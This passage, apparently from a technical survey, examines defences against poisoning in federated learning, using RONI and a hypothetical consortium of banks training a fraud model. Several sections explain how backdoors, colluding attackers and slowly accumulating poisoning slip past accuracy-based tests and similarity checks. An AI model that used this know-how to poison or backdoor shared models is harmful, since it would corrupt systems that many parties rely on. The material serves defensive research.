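A threshold lets the number of updates flagged vary from round to round, and a coordinator could calibrate it on updates known to be honest, much as the spam researchers did with ordinary emails. *Dancing in the Dark* shows that the threshold is hard to set. Its experiments used data on credit card defaults to simulate several card companies training a model together. When four of the eight members poisoned the model, stricter thresholds removed the attackers sooner but also penalised honest members early on. In another test, all the members were honest and added random noise to their updates to protect their customers' privacy. Training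 succeeded with a threshold of 0.5% and moderate noise, but with heavier noise the system flagged every member and training failed.

*Robust Federated Learning under Adversarial Attacks via Loss-Based Client Clustering* (Kritharakis, Jakovetic and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that selects members without choosing a number or a threshold. The coordinator measures the validation loss of each member's model and splits the losses into a low group and a high group, starting with the lowest and highest values and assigning each of the others to the nearer group. It then averages only the models in the low group. This amounts to add-one scoring with β = 1, since the current model's loss is the same for every member and so doesn't affect the grouping. In tests with ten members, the method beat the plain average, the median, the trimmed mean and Krum against three basic attacks, including sign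 flipping.

However, the method finds two groups even when there is only one. Suppose five honest banks have losses of 0.30, 0.31, 0.33, 0.34 and 0.35. The method puts the first two in the low group and rejects the other three. A sensible safeguard would be to reject the high group only when the gap between the groups is larger than noise could explain, but that again requires a threshold.

### Results against newer attacks

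*FedGraM* (2025) used the error-based form of RONI as a baseline. In the setting closest to a consortium, 50 members, 10% of them attackers, took part in every round. They trained a classifier on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, and the data differed moderately between members. The table shows the highest accuracy (%) each method reached during training.

| Attack | Plain average | RONI | Trimmed mean |
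| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A Little is Enough | 79.2 | 77.8 | 74.6 |
| The trimmed-mean attack described above | 58.4 | 80.4 | 74.3 |
| MinMax | 65.6 | 49.5 | 75.3 |
| MinSum | 15.7 | 23.5 | 73.4 |

The MinMax and MinSum attacks push the model as far as possible in a harmful direction while keeping the malicious update close to the honest ones. RONI did well against one attack but worse than no defence against another, and the good result did not hold on a different dataset. On photographs of house numbers, under the trimmed-mean attack, plain averaging had 87.4% accuracy and RONI only 19.8%, about what a model would get by always answering with the most common digit.

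*FedGraM* promotes a rival method, and it tested RONI with error rates, which had performed worse than loss in the 2019 experiments. Recording the highest accuracy also overstates the performance of any defence that worked for a while and then collapsed. The larger benchmark by Zhang and colleagues does not resolve the question, because its 17 defences do not include RONI, ERR or LFR.

In another *FedGraM* experiment, where the coordinator chose 50 of 500 members for each round, RONI did much worse as the share of attackers grew. Under the MinSum attack, its accuracy was 69.0% when 5% of the members were attackers, 25.1% at 10%, and 19.6% at 15%. More attackers do more damage under any rule, but the trimmed mean still reached 58.3% at 15%. RONI seems to have particular difficulty with attackers who work together.

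### How two attackers hide each other

Suppose two members each send an update that ruins the model on its own. The error rate is 0.1 if the aggregate contains neither update and 0.9 if it contains one or both. On a task with ten equally common digits, random guessing also has an error rate of 0.9, so adding the second harmful update can hardly make the model worse.

When the coordinator leaves out only the first attacker, the error stays at 0.9 because the second is still there. Leaving out only the second gives the same result. Both get a leave-one-out score of zero and pass the test, although removing them together would reduce the error by 0.8.

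Two attackers hide each other this completely only when one of them is enough to do all the damage. If a second member in the one-parameter example also sent −2.0, removing either of the two would still reduce the loss from 1.44 to 0.5625.

Krum's selection rule tends to create this situation, which may explain why LFR left an error rate of 0.58. Krum adopts a single member's model, so leaving out any other member usually changes nothing. The attackers in that experiment sent models close together, which made Krum more likely to select one of them. If the coordinator leaves out the selected attacker, Krum can select another with a nearly identical model. Almost every member then scores close to zero, and the coordinator has little basis for deciding which 20 to remove.

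Add-one scores detect these attackers because the coordinator tests each update without the others. If the current model has an error rate of 0.2, either attacker alone raises it to 0.9 and scores +0.7. But two attackers can also split an attack so that each update is harmless alone and only the combination does damage. Add-one scores don't detect that attack, but leave-one-out scores do, since removing either attacker repairs the model. Both tests fail when there are three attackers and any two are enough to do the damage, because one alone does no harm and removing one still leaves two.

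A small consortium can search more thoroughly. Five banks can form only 31 groups, counting single banks and all five together, so the coordinator could evaluate the aggregate of every group. (The Shapley value, a measure of contribution discussed later, uses the same evaluations.) Twenty members can form more than a million groups. Choosing the best of many groups also increases the risk that the chosen group scored well on the validation set only by chance.

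*Pigeon-SL* (2025) describes a method that takes less computation, designed for split learning, a related technique in which members and a server each run part of the model. It sorts the members into one more group than the maximum number of attackers, so at least one group must be free of them. The server keeps the result from the group with the lowest validation loss. In a consortium of five banks with at most one attacker, the coordinator would need only two groups and would evaluate only two models. But it would discard the work of at least one honest bank in every round, possibly including the only update from a bank that had seen a new kind of fraud.

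## The validation data, and why honest members with unusual data are rejected

An impact score measures harm only on the examples in the validation set, so it doesn't count an update's improvements on inputs that the set lacks, as with the fake invoices in the spam filter. Honest members with unusual data can therefore fail the test, and almost all of them did in an early trial of RONI on federated learning.

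### Nine of ten honest members flagged

Fung and colleagues ran this trial in 2018. They reused the ten members from their Sybil experiment described earlier, each holding images of a single digit, and added five Sybils that taught the model to read 1s as 7s. The coordinator scored all 15 members in each of 3,000 rounds, using 10,000 validation images spread evenly over the ten digits. Every member except the honest holder of the 1s scored as harmful in every round.

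The test caught all five Sybils, but it also flagged nine of the ten honest members. A coordinator that acted on the scores in any round would have kept only the update trained on 1s. A higher threshold would not have solved the problem, because the total scores did not separate the Sybils from most of the honest members.

Fung and colleagues give two reasons for the rejections. Each update came from a small random batch of images, so an honest update could point the wrong way by chance. Members' data also looked nothing like the validation set. Chance would cause occasional failures rather than 3,000 in a row, so the mismatch in the data must explain most of the result.

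A member that has only 3s trains the model to output "3" more often, so the model recognises more 3s but misclassifies more 5s and 8s. Suppose the model initially classifies 900 of each digit's 1,000 validation images correctly. If the update raises that number to 950 for 3s and lowers it to 880 for each of the other nine digits, the model gains 50 correct answers and loses 180, and its error rate rises by 1.3 percentage points. When the coordinator averages all the updates, the other members' updates cancel most of this damage. The member with the 1s probably passed because the Sybils had already trained the model to classify 1s as 7s, which left up to 1,000 errors for that member's update to correct.

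The trial tested each update on its own, as the add-one score does, and this made the problem worse. Suppose a model has one parameter, and its validation loss is the parameter's squared distance from 1. The best value is 0 for member A's data and 2 for member B's. When the parameter is at 1, A sends −1 and B sends +1. With β = 1/2, either update alone raises the loss from 0 to 0.25, so both members look harmful. But the two updates average to zero, so applying both leaves the loss at 0. If the coordinator leaves out A, the parameter moves to 2 and the loss rises to 1, so A's leave-one-out score is −1, and B's is the same.

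The same thing happens in any model that has reached its lowest validation loss, because no single update can improve it and so no honest member can earn a good add-one score. If the honest updates cancel out, removing one can only make the model worse, so leave-one-out scores favour every honest member. Leave-one-out scoring would probably have saved most of the honest members in the trial from rejection, but it might have missed the Sybils, since removing one Sybil leaves four others doing the same damage.

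### A bank with a rare type of fraud

Real banks are less extreme than members with one digit each, because every bank has plenty of ordinary payments. But suppose only the fifth bank in the consortium has met forged invoices. Its update lowers the error rate on forged invoices by 40 percentage points. It also raises the error rate on all other transactions by 0.1 points, because the model now raises a few more false alarms. If forged invoices make up a share q of the validation set, the impact score in percentage points is

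impact score = 0.1 · (1 − q) − 40 · q

The score is positive, meaning harm, whenever q is below about 0.25%. A set of 10,000 transactions would contain about 55 frauds at the rate in the simulated data, and at least 25 of them would have to be forged invoices for the update to look helpful. If only five are, the update makes the model get two more forged invoices right and ten more of the other transactions wrong, for a score of +0.08. An attacker whose update makes the model miss eight more frauds gets the same score.

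Weighting the errors can help show the benefit of a member's unusual data. If the consortium counts a missed fraud as ten times as bad as a false alarm, three forged invoices in the validation set are enough to show it, but no weighting can do so if the set has none.

### A test set held by the coordinator

It is simplest for the coordinator to hold the validation set, but someone has to supply the data. *FedGraM* suggests that one of the data owners could act as the server and collect a small set, or that all members could contribute to a shared one. Either way, the members have to trust whoever chooses and labels the examples.

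*FedGraM* also tested its method with an incomplete validation set. The method needs only one example per class and removes the models that are worst at telling the classes apart. When the set covered only some of the classes, the method still worked against certain attacks, but it failed against the MinSum attack on all three image collections. Those collections have a fixed list of classes, so a coordinator can see which ones the validation set lacks. A fraud consortium has no such list, because criminals keep inventing new types of fraud.

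### A small trusted set that supplies a reference update

Cao, Fang and colleagues (2020), in *FLTrust*, use the coordinator's data for training instead of testing. The coordinator collects a small, clean "root dataset", by default 100 examples, and trains on it each round as if it were a member. This produces a reference update, Δ₀. The coordinator then gives each member's update a trust score based on its direction:

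trust scoreₖ = max(0, cos(Δₖ, Δ₀))

The cosine is 1 if the two updates point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. The coordinator rescales every update to the length of Δ₀ and averages the results, using the trust scores as weights. The size of an update therefore doesn't affect its influence, and an update that points away from the reference has no influence.

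Cao and colleagues tested FLTrust on six datasets with 20% of the members malicious. On handwritten digits split unevenly among 100 members, an attack designed against the trimmed mean and median raised the median rule's error rate from 0.06 to 0.43, but raised FLTrust's only from 0.05 to 0.06. The root dataset's 100 examples were not enough to train a good model on their own, giving an error rate of 0.21.

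These results depend on a root dataset that resembles the members' combined data. Cao and colleagues also tried root datasets that over-represented one of the ten classes. The table gives FLTrust's error rates for the digits and for small photographs (CIFAR-10), with no attack and with an attack designed to defeat it.

| Share of root dataset from one class | Digits, no attack | Digits, attack | Photographs, no attack | Photographs, attack |
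| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% (balanced) | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| 40% | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.27 |
| 60% | 0.08 | 0.13 | 0.21 | 0.68 |
| 80% | 0.11 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 100% | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

FLTrust tolerated a moderate imbalance well, but when 80% of the root dataset came from one class, the photograph model had an error rate of 0.90, no better than guessing among ten classes, even though every member was honest. The reference update probably favoured one class so strongly that honest updates about the other classes got little weight.

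A random sample of 100 transactions would be a poor root dataset for fraud detection. At a fraud rate of 0.55%, it has a 58% chance of containing no fraud, and the reference update would then teach the model to flag nothing. The coordinator would have to pick frauds deliberately, and the types it chose would determine which banks' updates get a high trust score. An update about forged invoices could get a score of zero because it is unrelated to the frauds in the root dataset.

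Cao and colleagues prove a limit on how far any number of attackers can push the model. But the proof assumes that every member's data and the root dataset come from the same distribution, so it doesn't cover non-IID data. They also acknowledge that FLTrust may fail if somebody poisons the root dataset, and suggest that a company could have its own employees create and label the examples. This is easier for handwritten digits than for fraud, where the correct label may depend on an investigation.

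### Members as testers

The members together have far more varied data than any coordinator could collect. *BaFFLe* (Andreina, Marson and colleagues, 2020) has members test the combined model on their own private data. After each round, the coordinator sends the new model and about 20 earlier ones to a group of testers. Each tester calculates how the error rate for each class changed from one model to the next, and votes to reject the new model if the latest change differs markedly from the earlier ones. If enough testers object, the coordinator goes back to the previous model.

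In one experiment, 100 members trained a model on small photographs, and an attacker tried to make it label cars in front of striped backgrounds as birds. The coordinator asked ten members to test each model and rejected it if five objected. The testers had no examples of the attack, but they caught every attempt and wrongly rejected only 2% to 3% of clean models. When the coordinator ran the same test on its own data, it also caught every attempt but wrongly rejected 11% to 19% of clean models. The variety of the members' data therefore mainly reduced false alarms.

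However, BaFFLe accepts or rejects each round as a whole. A rejection discards every member's work and does not identify who caused the problem, so the votes cannot serve as impact scores for individual members.

Honest testers can also be wrong, because each sees only its own kind of data. When an attacker who knew about BaFFLe adapted its updates, up to half of the ten testers misjudged the model. Andreina and colleagues calculate that at this error rate BaFFLe can tolerate three dishonest testers out of ten. In a consortium of five banks, the same formula allows one. If one bank lies and two of the four honest banks miss an attack, only two banks vote against the poisoned model, so two votes must be enough to reject it. But then the dishonest bank can block a good model if just one honest bank votes against it by mistake.

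Zheng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *FedReview*, have members test each update separately, which comes closer to RONI. The coordinator picks reviewers from the members that are not sending updates in that round, so nobody reviews their own work. The review works like this:

1. Each reviewer adds each update to the current model and measures the loss on its own data.
2. It finds the median loss and the median distance of the losses from that value. It counts an update as suspicious if its loss is above the median by more than this distance.
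3. It sends the coordinator the number of suspicious updates and a ranking of all the updates.
4. The coordinator takes the median of the reviewers' numbers and removes that many updates, choosing those that most reviewers ranked as worst.

In the experiments, 20 of the 100 members were malicious. They sent the average update multiplied by −5 and lied when they acted as reviewers. On the small photographs, FedReview reached 84.6% accuracy, compared with 11.3% for the trimmed mean. Without an attack, FedReview and the plain average both reached 87.8%.

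The rule in step 2 flags updates even when everyone is honest. By definition, about half of the losses are further from the median than the median distance, and if the losses are spread evenly around the median, half of those are above it. Each reviewer will therefore call about a quarter of honest updates suspicious. This did no visible damage in a federation of 100 members with plenty of similar data. In a consortium of five banks, it would remove about one update per round, and the bank with unusual data would be the most likely to be excluded.

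For non-IID data, Zheng and colleagues have reviewers test on a sample with equal numbers from each class. In most settings, this kept accuracy only 2% to 4% below that of plain averaging with no attack. But a reviewer can balance only the classes it has. Four banks that have never seen a forged invoice cannot include one in their samples, so they will measure only an update's false alarms. Reviewers also see other members' individual updates, which can reveal information about the data used to train them. BaFFLe avoids this by showing testers only the combined model.

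### Methods that need no test data

Hallaji, Razavi-Far and Saif (2025), in *FedNIA*, feed random noise into each member's model and record how strongly its artificial neurons respond. The coordinator trains an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and reconstruct its input, on the responses of the current shared model. It then uses the autoencoder to reconstruct the responses of each member's model. A large reconstruction error means that the member's model behaves unlike the shared one. The coordinator rejects a model if its error is above

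mean error + λ · standard deviation

The mean and standard deviation are those of all the members' errors in that round, and λ is 2 by default.

With FedNIA, the coordinator needs no labelled examples, but it has to trust the shared model, and the method assumes that most members are honest. Hallaji and colleagues tested it with 50 members, up to 20% of them malicious, on moderately non-IID data. For every kind of attack, it ranked first among the methods compared. Lowering λ to 1 let fewer attackers through but rejected more honest members, while raising it to 3 had the opposite effect. Hallaji and colleagues acknowledge that the method might fail if members' data differ extremely.

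The default setting also cannot work in a consortium of five. With five values, none can be more than two standard deviations above the mean. If four banks have errors of 1 and the fifth has an error of 101, the mean is 21 and the standard deviation is 40, so the threshold is exactly 101 and the fifth bank passes. A smaller λ would fix this but would cause more false alarms.

FedNIA detects unusual behaviour rather than harm, so a bank with a rare type of fraud could still fail. In *KeTS*, Gangwal, Conti and Pauselli (2025) address this problem by comparing each member with its own past instead of with the other members. They argue that an honest member's updates stay fairly consistent because they keep pulling the model towards its own data, while the updates of an attacker who calculates a new attack each round are more erratic. Every member starts with a trust score of 1. The score falls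 when an update differs in direction or size from the member's previous one, and drops to zero if the direction reverses (a cosine below 0). The coordinator then looks for a gap in the distribution of scores and excludes the members below it.

Gangwal and colleagues tested KeTS against six untargeted attacks on images of digits and clothing. On average, it beat the best existing defence by more than 24% on the digits and 14% on the clothing. They say that FLTrust often mistakes honest members for attackers when data are highly non-IID, because the root dataset differs too much from each member's data.

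Consistent updates don't prove that a member is honest, though. A bank that trains on the same mislabelled frauds every round may send very consistent updates. When an honest bank meets forged invoices for the first time, its updates may suddenly change direction, and it may lose trust just when its data become most valuable to the others.

FoolsGold, a method from Fung and colleagues, adds up each member's past updates and reduces the weight of members whose totals look alike. They reason that honest members have different data, while Sybils share a goal. This favours a bank with unusual data. In tests with five Sybils and various splits of the data, the model misclassified fewer than 1% of the targeted images. But FoolsGold performed worst against a lone attacker, because no other member was sending similar updates. An honest bank with a rare type of fraud and a lone dishonest bank can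 both send steady updates unlike anyone else's. To tell them apart, the consortium needs labelled examples of that fraud.

### When the members compete with each other

Since the validation set determines which updates count as harmful, each bank has a reason to want a set that resembles its own customers. Suppose one bank handles 60% of the consortium's transactions and the other four handle 10% each. An update lowers the error rate by 0.2 percentage points at the large bank and raises it by 0.2 points at each of the others. If the banks supply validation examples in proportion to their transactions, the impact score is −0.04 and the update passes. With equal numbers from each bank, the score is +0.12 and it fails.

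The coordinator could instead calculate a separate score on each bank's examples, and reject an update only if it harms most banks and clearly helps none. The benefit of learning about forged invoices would then show up in the fifth bank's score. But a dishonest bank could supply examples chosen to make its own update look good.

A bank that knows the validation examples can also train on them. Suppose it supplied 2,000 of the 10,000 examples, and training on them corrects 100 errors. Its impact score then falls by one percentage point, which is enough to hide 100 new errors elsewhere in the set. The coordinator can make this harder by drawing new examples after the updates arrive, as in the method of Xie and colleagues.

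The consortium can also leave out a bank's own examples when scoring that bank, but this rule hurts the honest bank with unusual data most. If the fifth bank supplied all the forged invoices, leaving them out removes every example on which its update helps. The consortium would then need forged invoices from another source, such as an auditor or a payment network.

Using the banks as testers lets them give a rival's update a falsely bad score. Suppose each bank scores the other four banks' updates, and the coordinator uses the median score. If one bank's update gets honest scores of −0.20, −0.15 and −0.10, and a rival reports +3, the median is −0.125 and the update passes. If two rivals report +3 and the honest scores are −0.20 and −0.10, the median is +1.45 and the update fails. The lying reviewers in the FedReview experiments were trying to protect poisoned updates, so those results are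 weak evidence about banks that want to exclude a particular competitor.

Such lies would be hard to prove, because a bank that has never seen a forged invoice may honestly find that the model works slightly worse for its own customers after the fifth bank's update.

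## Poisoning that the accuracy test does not see

Gaps in a validation set can make honest updates look harmful, and they can also hide harmful ones. If no validation example contains a backdoor's trigger, the update that installs the backdoor can have an impact score of zero. Harmful updates can also pass the test if each does only a little damage, because the attack is spread over many rounds or several members.

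### Damage outside the validation set

Suppose the coordinator has 10,000 validation transactions and a backdoor's trigger appears in ten of them. If an update makes the model misclassify all ten, the measured error rate rises by at most 0.1 percentage points. The update will also change other answers. If it introduces errors on 1% of transactions and corrects errors on another 1%, the score has a standard deviation of about 0.14 points, so the effect of complete failure on the trigger is smaller than the noise.

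The update can even look helpful, because a dishonest bank may train on its real transactions as well as the poisoned ones. If the real transactions lower the error rate by 0.3 points, the impact score is −0.2.

More validation data reduces the noise, but it helps with only some triggers. Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2022), in *Back to the Drawing Board*, distinguish two kinds of backdoor. A semantic backdoor responds to something ordinary inputs can contain, such as stripes behind a car, so a coordinator with varied data may have examples of it. An artificial backdoor responds to a pattern that the attacker adds to an input to trigger it. Only the attacker knows the pattern, and genuine data are unlikely to contain it, however much the coordinator collects.

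Ordinary accuracy does not reliably reveal either kind. In a 2025 benchmark, Zhang and colleagues tested BadNets, an early backdoor attack, against many defences. On average, the attack lowered accuracy from 95.1% to 94.2% on handwritten digits and from 71.2% to 69.7% on the small photographs of CIFAR-10. But when an image contained the trigger, the model gave the attacker's chosen answer 73% of the time for digits and 74% for photographs. In another test on digits, with 50 members, raising the number of attackers from five to 24 made backdoors more successful but left ordinary accuracy almost unchanged.

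### Damage spread over many rounds

RONI applies its threshold to each round separately. If the threshold is 0.2 points, a member whose updates each raise the error rate by 0.1 points passes every round. After 100 rounds, the damage could reach ten points. Honest training repairs some of it, so the total depends on whether the harmful updates add up or cancel out.

*Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency* (2025) found that earlier attacks often cancelled themselves out because they raised a parameter in one round and lowered it in the next. Under the trimmed-mean attack described earlier, this happened to more than 40% of the parameters per round late in training, and the model recovered. The paper's attack, PoisonedFL, pushes the model in the same direction throughout, so small effects accumulate.

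The experiments had 1,200 genuine participants and one fake participant for every five genuine ones. On CIFAR-10, PoisonedFL raised the error rate to between 81% and 90% under FLTrust, under FLAME, which filters updates by direction, and under a cap on the length of updates. On a dataset of shopping records, FLTrust gave malicious updates an average trust score of 0.008 and honest ones 0.007. FLDetector, a defence that flags members whose updates are inconsistent over time, classified every attacker as honest. KeTS also treats consistency as a sign of honesty, so it may have the same weakness.

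The paper did not test RONI. A final model with an error rate of 90% would fail any accuracy test, but we can't infer from this whether any single update would have crossed RONI's threshold.

Watching the error rate may not reveal the damage either. *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* reports that the training error kept falling during its attacks, although the finished model was worse than it should have been. A coordinator that returns to an earlier model when errors suddenly rise would have had no reason to do so. Shejwalkar and colleagues point out that a company whose model reaches 80% accuracy may never learn that it could have reached 85%.

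RONI provides part of the missing comparison by evaluating the model without a given member's contribution, but only for one round at a time. To measure the accumulated effect, the coordinator could train a second model over the same rounds without the suspected member. With five banks, this would be practical to do occasionally. It would still reveal only damage that affects the model's performance on the validation set.

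### Damage divided among members

Attackers who hide each other from the impact test, as described earlier, need not do much damage individually.

Suppose the model flags a payment as fraud if its score is above 0, and a forged invoice has a score of 1.0. Four members each send an update that lowers the score by 0.4, and the effects add up. Together they lower it to −0.6, so the model misses the fraud. Any one of the updates alone would leave the score at 0.6, and removing any one from the full set would leave it at −0.2. The model's answer doesn't change in either version of the test, so all four members pass.

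Measuring loss instead of errors helps a little. If the model converts scores to probabilities with a logistic function, one update raises the loss on this invoice from 0.31 to 0.44. But if such invoices make up 0.1% of the validation set, the average loss rises by only about 0.0001. The coordinator would have to measure the loss on these invoices separately to notice the increase.

Zhang and colleagues also tested a distributed backdoor, in which each attacker teaches the model a different part of the trigger. It succeeded 40% of the time on digits and 63% on photographs, less often than BadNets. Ordinary accuracy again stayed within two points of its level without an attack.

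### Testing the effect on a known target

If the defender knows which input the attacker is after, it can measure the effect on that input alone. Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues (2018), in *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?*, developed this idea as target-aware RONI, or tRONI. It starts from a mistake that the defender has already discovered and looks for the training examples that caused it:

1. Draw several small subsets of the training data, choosing ones that produce classifiers that get the target right.
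2. Add one candidate example to each subset, train new classifiers and test them on the target.
3. Reject the candidate if the share of classifiers that now get the target wrong is above a threshold.
4. Go through the remaining examples again with a lower threshold, so that the most obvious culprits go first.

The subsets must be small enough for one example to make a difference, as in the original spam experiments. tRONI tests only the target, so thousands of unrelated examples cannot dilute the result.

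The defender must already know the target to use tRONI, so a bank could use it after discovering that the model had approved a forged invoice, but not to prevent the first such loss. Suciu and colleagues also warn that examples with a small individual effect may pass both RONI and tRONI, even if together they cause the mistake. Their attack, StingRay, uses such examples, and they report that it bypassed both tests. They expect attackers who know about tRONI to adapt to its thresholds.

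Suciu and colleagues tested individual training examples, but a consortium could apply the same idea to updates. The coordinator would save each round's model and updates. When a bank reported 20 missed forged invoices, the coordinator would recalculate every member's impact score on those 20 invoices alone. An update that made the model miss 12 of them would score +60 points, whereas the same 12 errors in a validation set of 10,000 would add only 0.12 points.

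Even a score like that would not prove bad faith. The coordinator would need other evidence, such as an auditor's inspection of the bank's data.

### Recent tests of other defences

*FedGraM*, discussed earlier, tested RONI against newer attacks. The other benchmarks from 2025 and 2026 described here tested only related defences, but they are still useful for choosing what to combine with RONI.

The table gives averages from the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, which covered eight untargeted and seven targeted attacks on both IID and non-IID data. A good defence has high accuracy in the first two columns of figures and a low attack success rate in the last two.

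| Defence | Accuracy under untargeted attacks, digits (%) | Accuracy under untargeted attacks, photographs (%) | Success of targeted attacks, digits (%) | Success of targeted attacks, photographs (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain average | 62.4 | 57.2 | 76.7 | 57.9 |
| Cap on update length | 77.9 | 65.4 | 75.6 | 54.5 |
| Trimmed mean | 59.1 | 61.8 | 69.2 | 62.2 |
| Median | 72.5 | 68.8 | 42.4 | 54.5 |
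| Multi-Krum | 57.2 | 64.6 | 32.5 | 8.6 |
| FLTrust | 92.0 | 72.0 | 18.8 | 46.3 |
| FLAME | 76.6 | 67.4 | 22.2 | 17.9 |

Capping the length of updates helped against untargeted attacks but did almost nothing against targeted ones, probably because a backdoor doesn't need a large update. Multi-Krum was much better against targeted attacks, especially on photographs, but did worse than plain averaging against untargeted attacks on digits. FLAME gave the most consistent results. It groups updates that point in similar directions, discards the rest, shortens any unusually long ones that remain and adds a little random noise to the result.

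In the test with 50 members, Zhang and colleagues compared four defences as the share of attackers rose from 10% to 48%. Under untargeted attacks, accuracy fell by about 35% with Krum, 20% with FLAME and only 1% with FLTrust. FLAME did best against targeted attacks. But almost no defence in the benchmark was reliable for non-IID data, the kind a consortium of banks would have.

Results for the same defence also vary widely between papers. In *Defending Against Backdoor Attacks via Alignment Checking in Model-Contrastive Federated Learning* (2026), BadNets attacks on images of clothing succeeded 92% to 98% of the time under plain averaging and about 3% with FoolsGold. *Coward* (2025), which used less conspicuous triggers, measured how many attackers each defence caught. On CIFAR-10, FoolsGold flagged 44% to 61% of the attackers and 44% to 57% of the honest members, so it was barely better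 than chance. On CIFAR-100, a similar set of photographs in 100 categories, it flagged nobody.

FLAME was just as erratic in *Coward*. On CIFAR-100, it caught 97% of the attackers with one split of the data and 5% with another. Across all the datasets, it also wrongly flagged 22% to 38% of honest members, which would be one or two banks per round in a consortium of five. *Coward*'s own method caught at least 98% of attackers and wrongly flagged less than 10% of honest members, though these are its developers' results.

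### When one member is a tenth of the federation

Shejwalkar and colleagues, from the University of Massachusetts Amherst and Google, argue that papers on poisoning exaggerate the danger to deployed systems. Many papers assume that attackers control 20% to 50% of participants. Google's Gboard keyboard has about a billion installations, so an attacker would need 250 million phones to control 25% of them. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider 0.1% of participants a realistic upper limit for attackers who can only corrupt data, and 0.01% for attackers who break into devices and change the updates directly.

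At those levels, plain averaging lost fairly little accuracy under untargeted attacks. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell from 86.6% to 85.1% with corrupted data and to 82.9% with corrupted updates. One reason is that the server picks only a few phones per round, so many rounds include no attackers. Simple defences such as a cap on update length reduced the damage further.

Neither condition holds in a consortium. All members usually take part in every round, and a single attacker makes up 10% of a consortium of ten and 20% of a consortium of five.

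*Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* found that its attacks became effective when attackers made up more than about 10% to 15% of the members. In *EnCAgg*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested a federation of 20 members, two of them malicious. In every round, each attacker independently chose whether to send a harmful or an honest update. Under plain averaging, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 82% to between 37% and 43%, depending on the attack. Accuracy on handwritten digits fell much less, from 99.4% to between 92.5% and 97.4%.

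A 10% share of attackers can be enough to ruin a model, although the damage depends on the task. The experiment differs slightly from having one bad bank in ten, because two attackers can coordinate. Some defences worked well. FLGuardian, which groups updates layer by layer, and EnCAgg both kept CIFAR-10 accuracy at about 80%. But EnCAgg needs the coordinator to know at least two members that are certainly honest, and competitors may find it hard to agree on who they are.

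Shejwalkar and colleagues also argue that, to corrupt a bank's updates in a consortium, an attacker would have to break into its systems and stay there throughout training, or the bank itself would have to break its contract and risk prosecution. They considered this so unlikely that they did not test it. Instead, they simulated 50 organisations where a small percentage of customers supplied bad records. These attacks had no effect, even with plain averaging.

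Other evidence supports the claim that corrupted data does less harm than corrupted updates. *Local Model Poisoning Attacks* reports an experiment with 20 attackers among 100 members. Under plain averaging, poisoned data raised the error rate from 0.10 to 0.15, while directly manipulated updates raised it to 0.54.

The argument about contracts is plausible, but it concerns how often attacks happen, not how much damage they do. It also covers only untargeted attacks. A criminal has more to gain from a model that misses one type of fraud than from one that fails in general, and may be able to poison the model without breaking into a bank. Customers create the transactions that banks train on, and if a bank fails to detect a fraud, it may record the payment as legitimate. Shejwalkar and colleagues left a related threat, poisoned examples with correct labels, to future work. Contracts and good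 security may make attacks on a consortium rare, but because the consortium is small, a successful attack could do serious damage.

### What other defences add to RONI

The best direct evidence on combinations comes from the 2019 tests of ERR and LFR with Krum, the median and the trimmed mean. The results under attack were mixed. Without an attack, removing 20 of the 100 members left the error rate unchanged under all three rules. Extra rejections therefore do little harm in a large federation whose members have similar data, but they could do much more harm among five banks with different kinds of fraud.

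A cap on update length is the easiest addition, since it needs no validation data and rejects nobody. If a harmful update passes RONI, the cap limits how far it can move the model in that round. The attacker needs more rounds to do the same damage, which gives the coordinator more chances to detect the attack. PoisonedFL still defeated a cap used alone, so the coordinator would also have to check for damage that accumulates over rounds.

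Similarity checks can catch colluding members even when the validation set contains no example of their target. If two banks send nearly identical updates round after round, the coordinator can investigate without knowing what the updates do. RONI can show that an unusual update is useful, provided the validation set covers the relevant fraud. *EnCAgg* mentions FLShield, a method that combines validation accuracy with a similarity measure, but does not include it in its experiments.

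The gain depends on how the coordinator combines the results. Suppose RONI rejects 3% of honest updates, as in the spam experiments, and a similarity check flags 33%, close to FLAME's rate on CIFAR-10. If the errors are independent and the coordinator rejects any update that fails either test, it loses 35% of honest updates. If it rejects only updates that fail both, it loses 1%, but every backdoor with an impact score of zero is accepted.

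A better use of the similarity check would be to decide which updates need a closer look. The coordinator could give a flagged update less weight for that round and check its separate scores on each bank's examples. But this wouldn't stop a bank acting alone that sends a small, ordinary-looking update containing an artificial backdoor. The cap doesn't affect such an update, no other member sends a matching one, and the validation set doesn't contain the trigger.

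## Free riders and the measurement of useful contributions

A free rider passes RONI because it does no measurable damage, unlike a backdoor, which can pass because its damage falls outside the validation set. Suppose the fifth bank stops training and returns the shared model unchanged. Its update is zero, so adding it doesn't change the model, and its add-one score is 0. The bank therefore passes in every round, since the threshold is meant to catch harm.

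Leave-one-out scores are less predictable. The earlier model has one parameter, which starts at 0 and should be 1, and its loss is the squared distance from 1. If four banks send 0.5 and a free rider sends 0, the average is 0.4 and the loss is 0.36. Without the free rider, the average is 0.5 and the loss is 0.25, so the free rider scores +0.11 for slowing the others down. But if the four banks overshoot by sending 1.25, the free rider's zero brings the average to exactly 1, so it scores −0.0625 and looks helpful. Both effects shrink as honest updates get smaller towards the end of training.

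Rejecting the update would not solve the problem anyway, because the bank that sent it still receives the finished model.

### Requiring a minimum contribution

To catch a free rider, the coordinator has to test whether a member's contribution helps the model instead of whether it does no harm. It could choose a minimum benefit δ and count a member as contributing only if its impact score is −δ or lower. Honest members will often fail this test, because one bank's contribution in one round is usually small.

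Suppose an honest bank's update corrects the model's answer on 1.1% of transactions and spoils it on 1%, a true improvement of 0.1 percentage points. With 10,000 validation transactions, the score has a standard deviation of about 0.145 points. If the minimum score is 0.05 points, the bank fails in more than a third of rounds. Reducing the failure rate to about 2% would take roughly 336,000 validation transactions. Every honest member also fails once the model has reached its lowest validation loss. A minimum therefore makes more sense for a whole training run than for a single round.

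### Checking whether a member has trained

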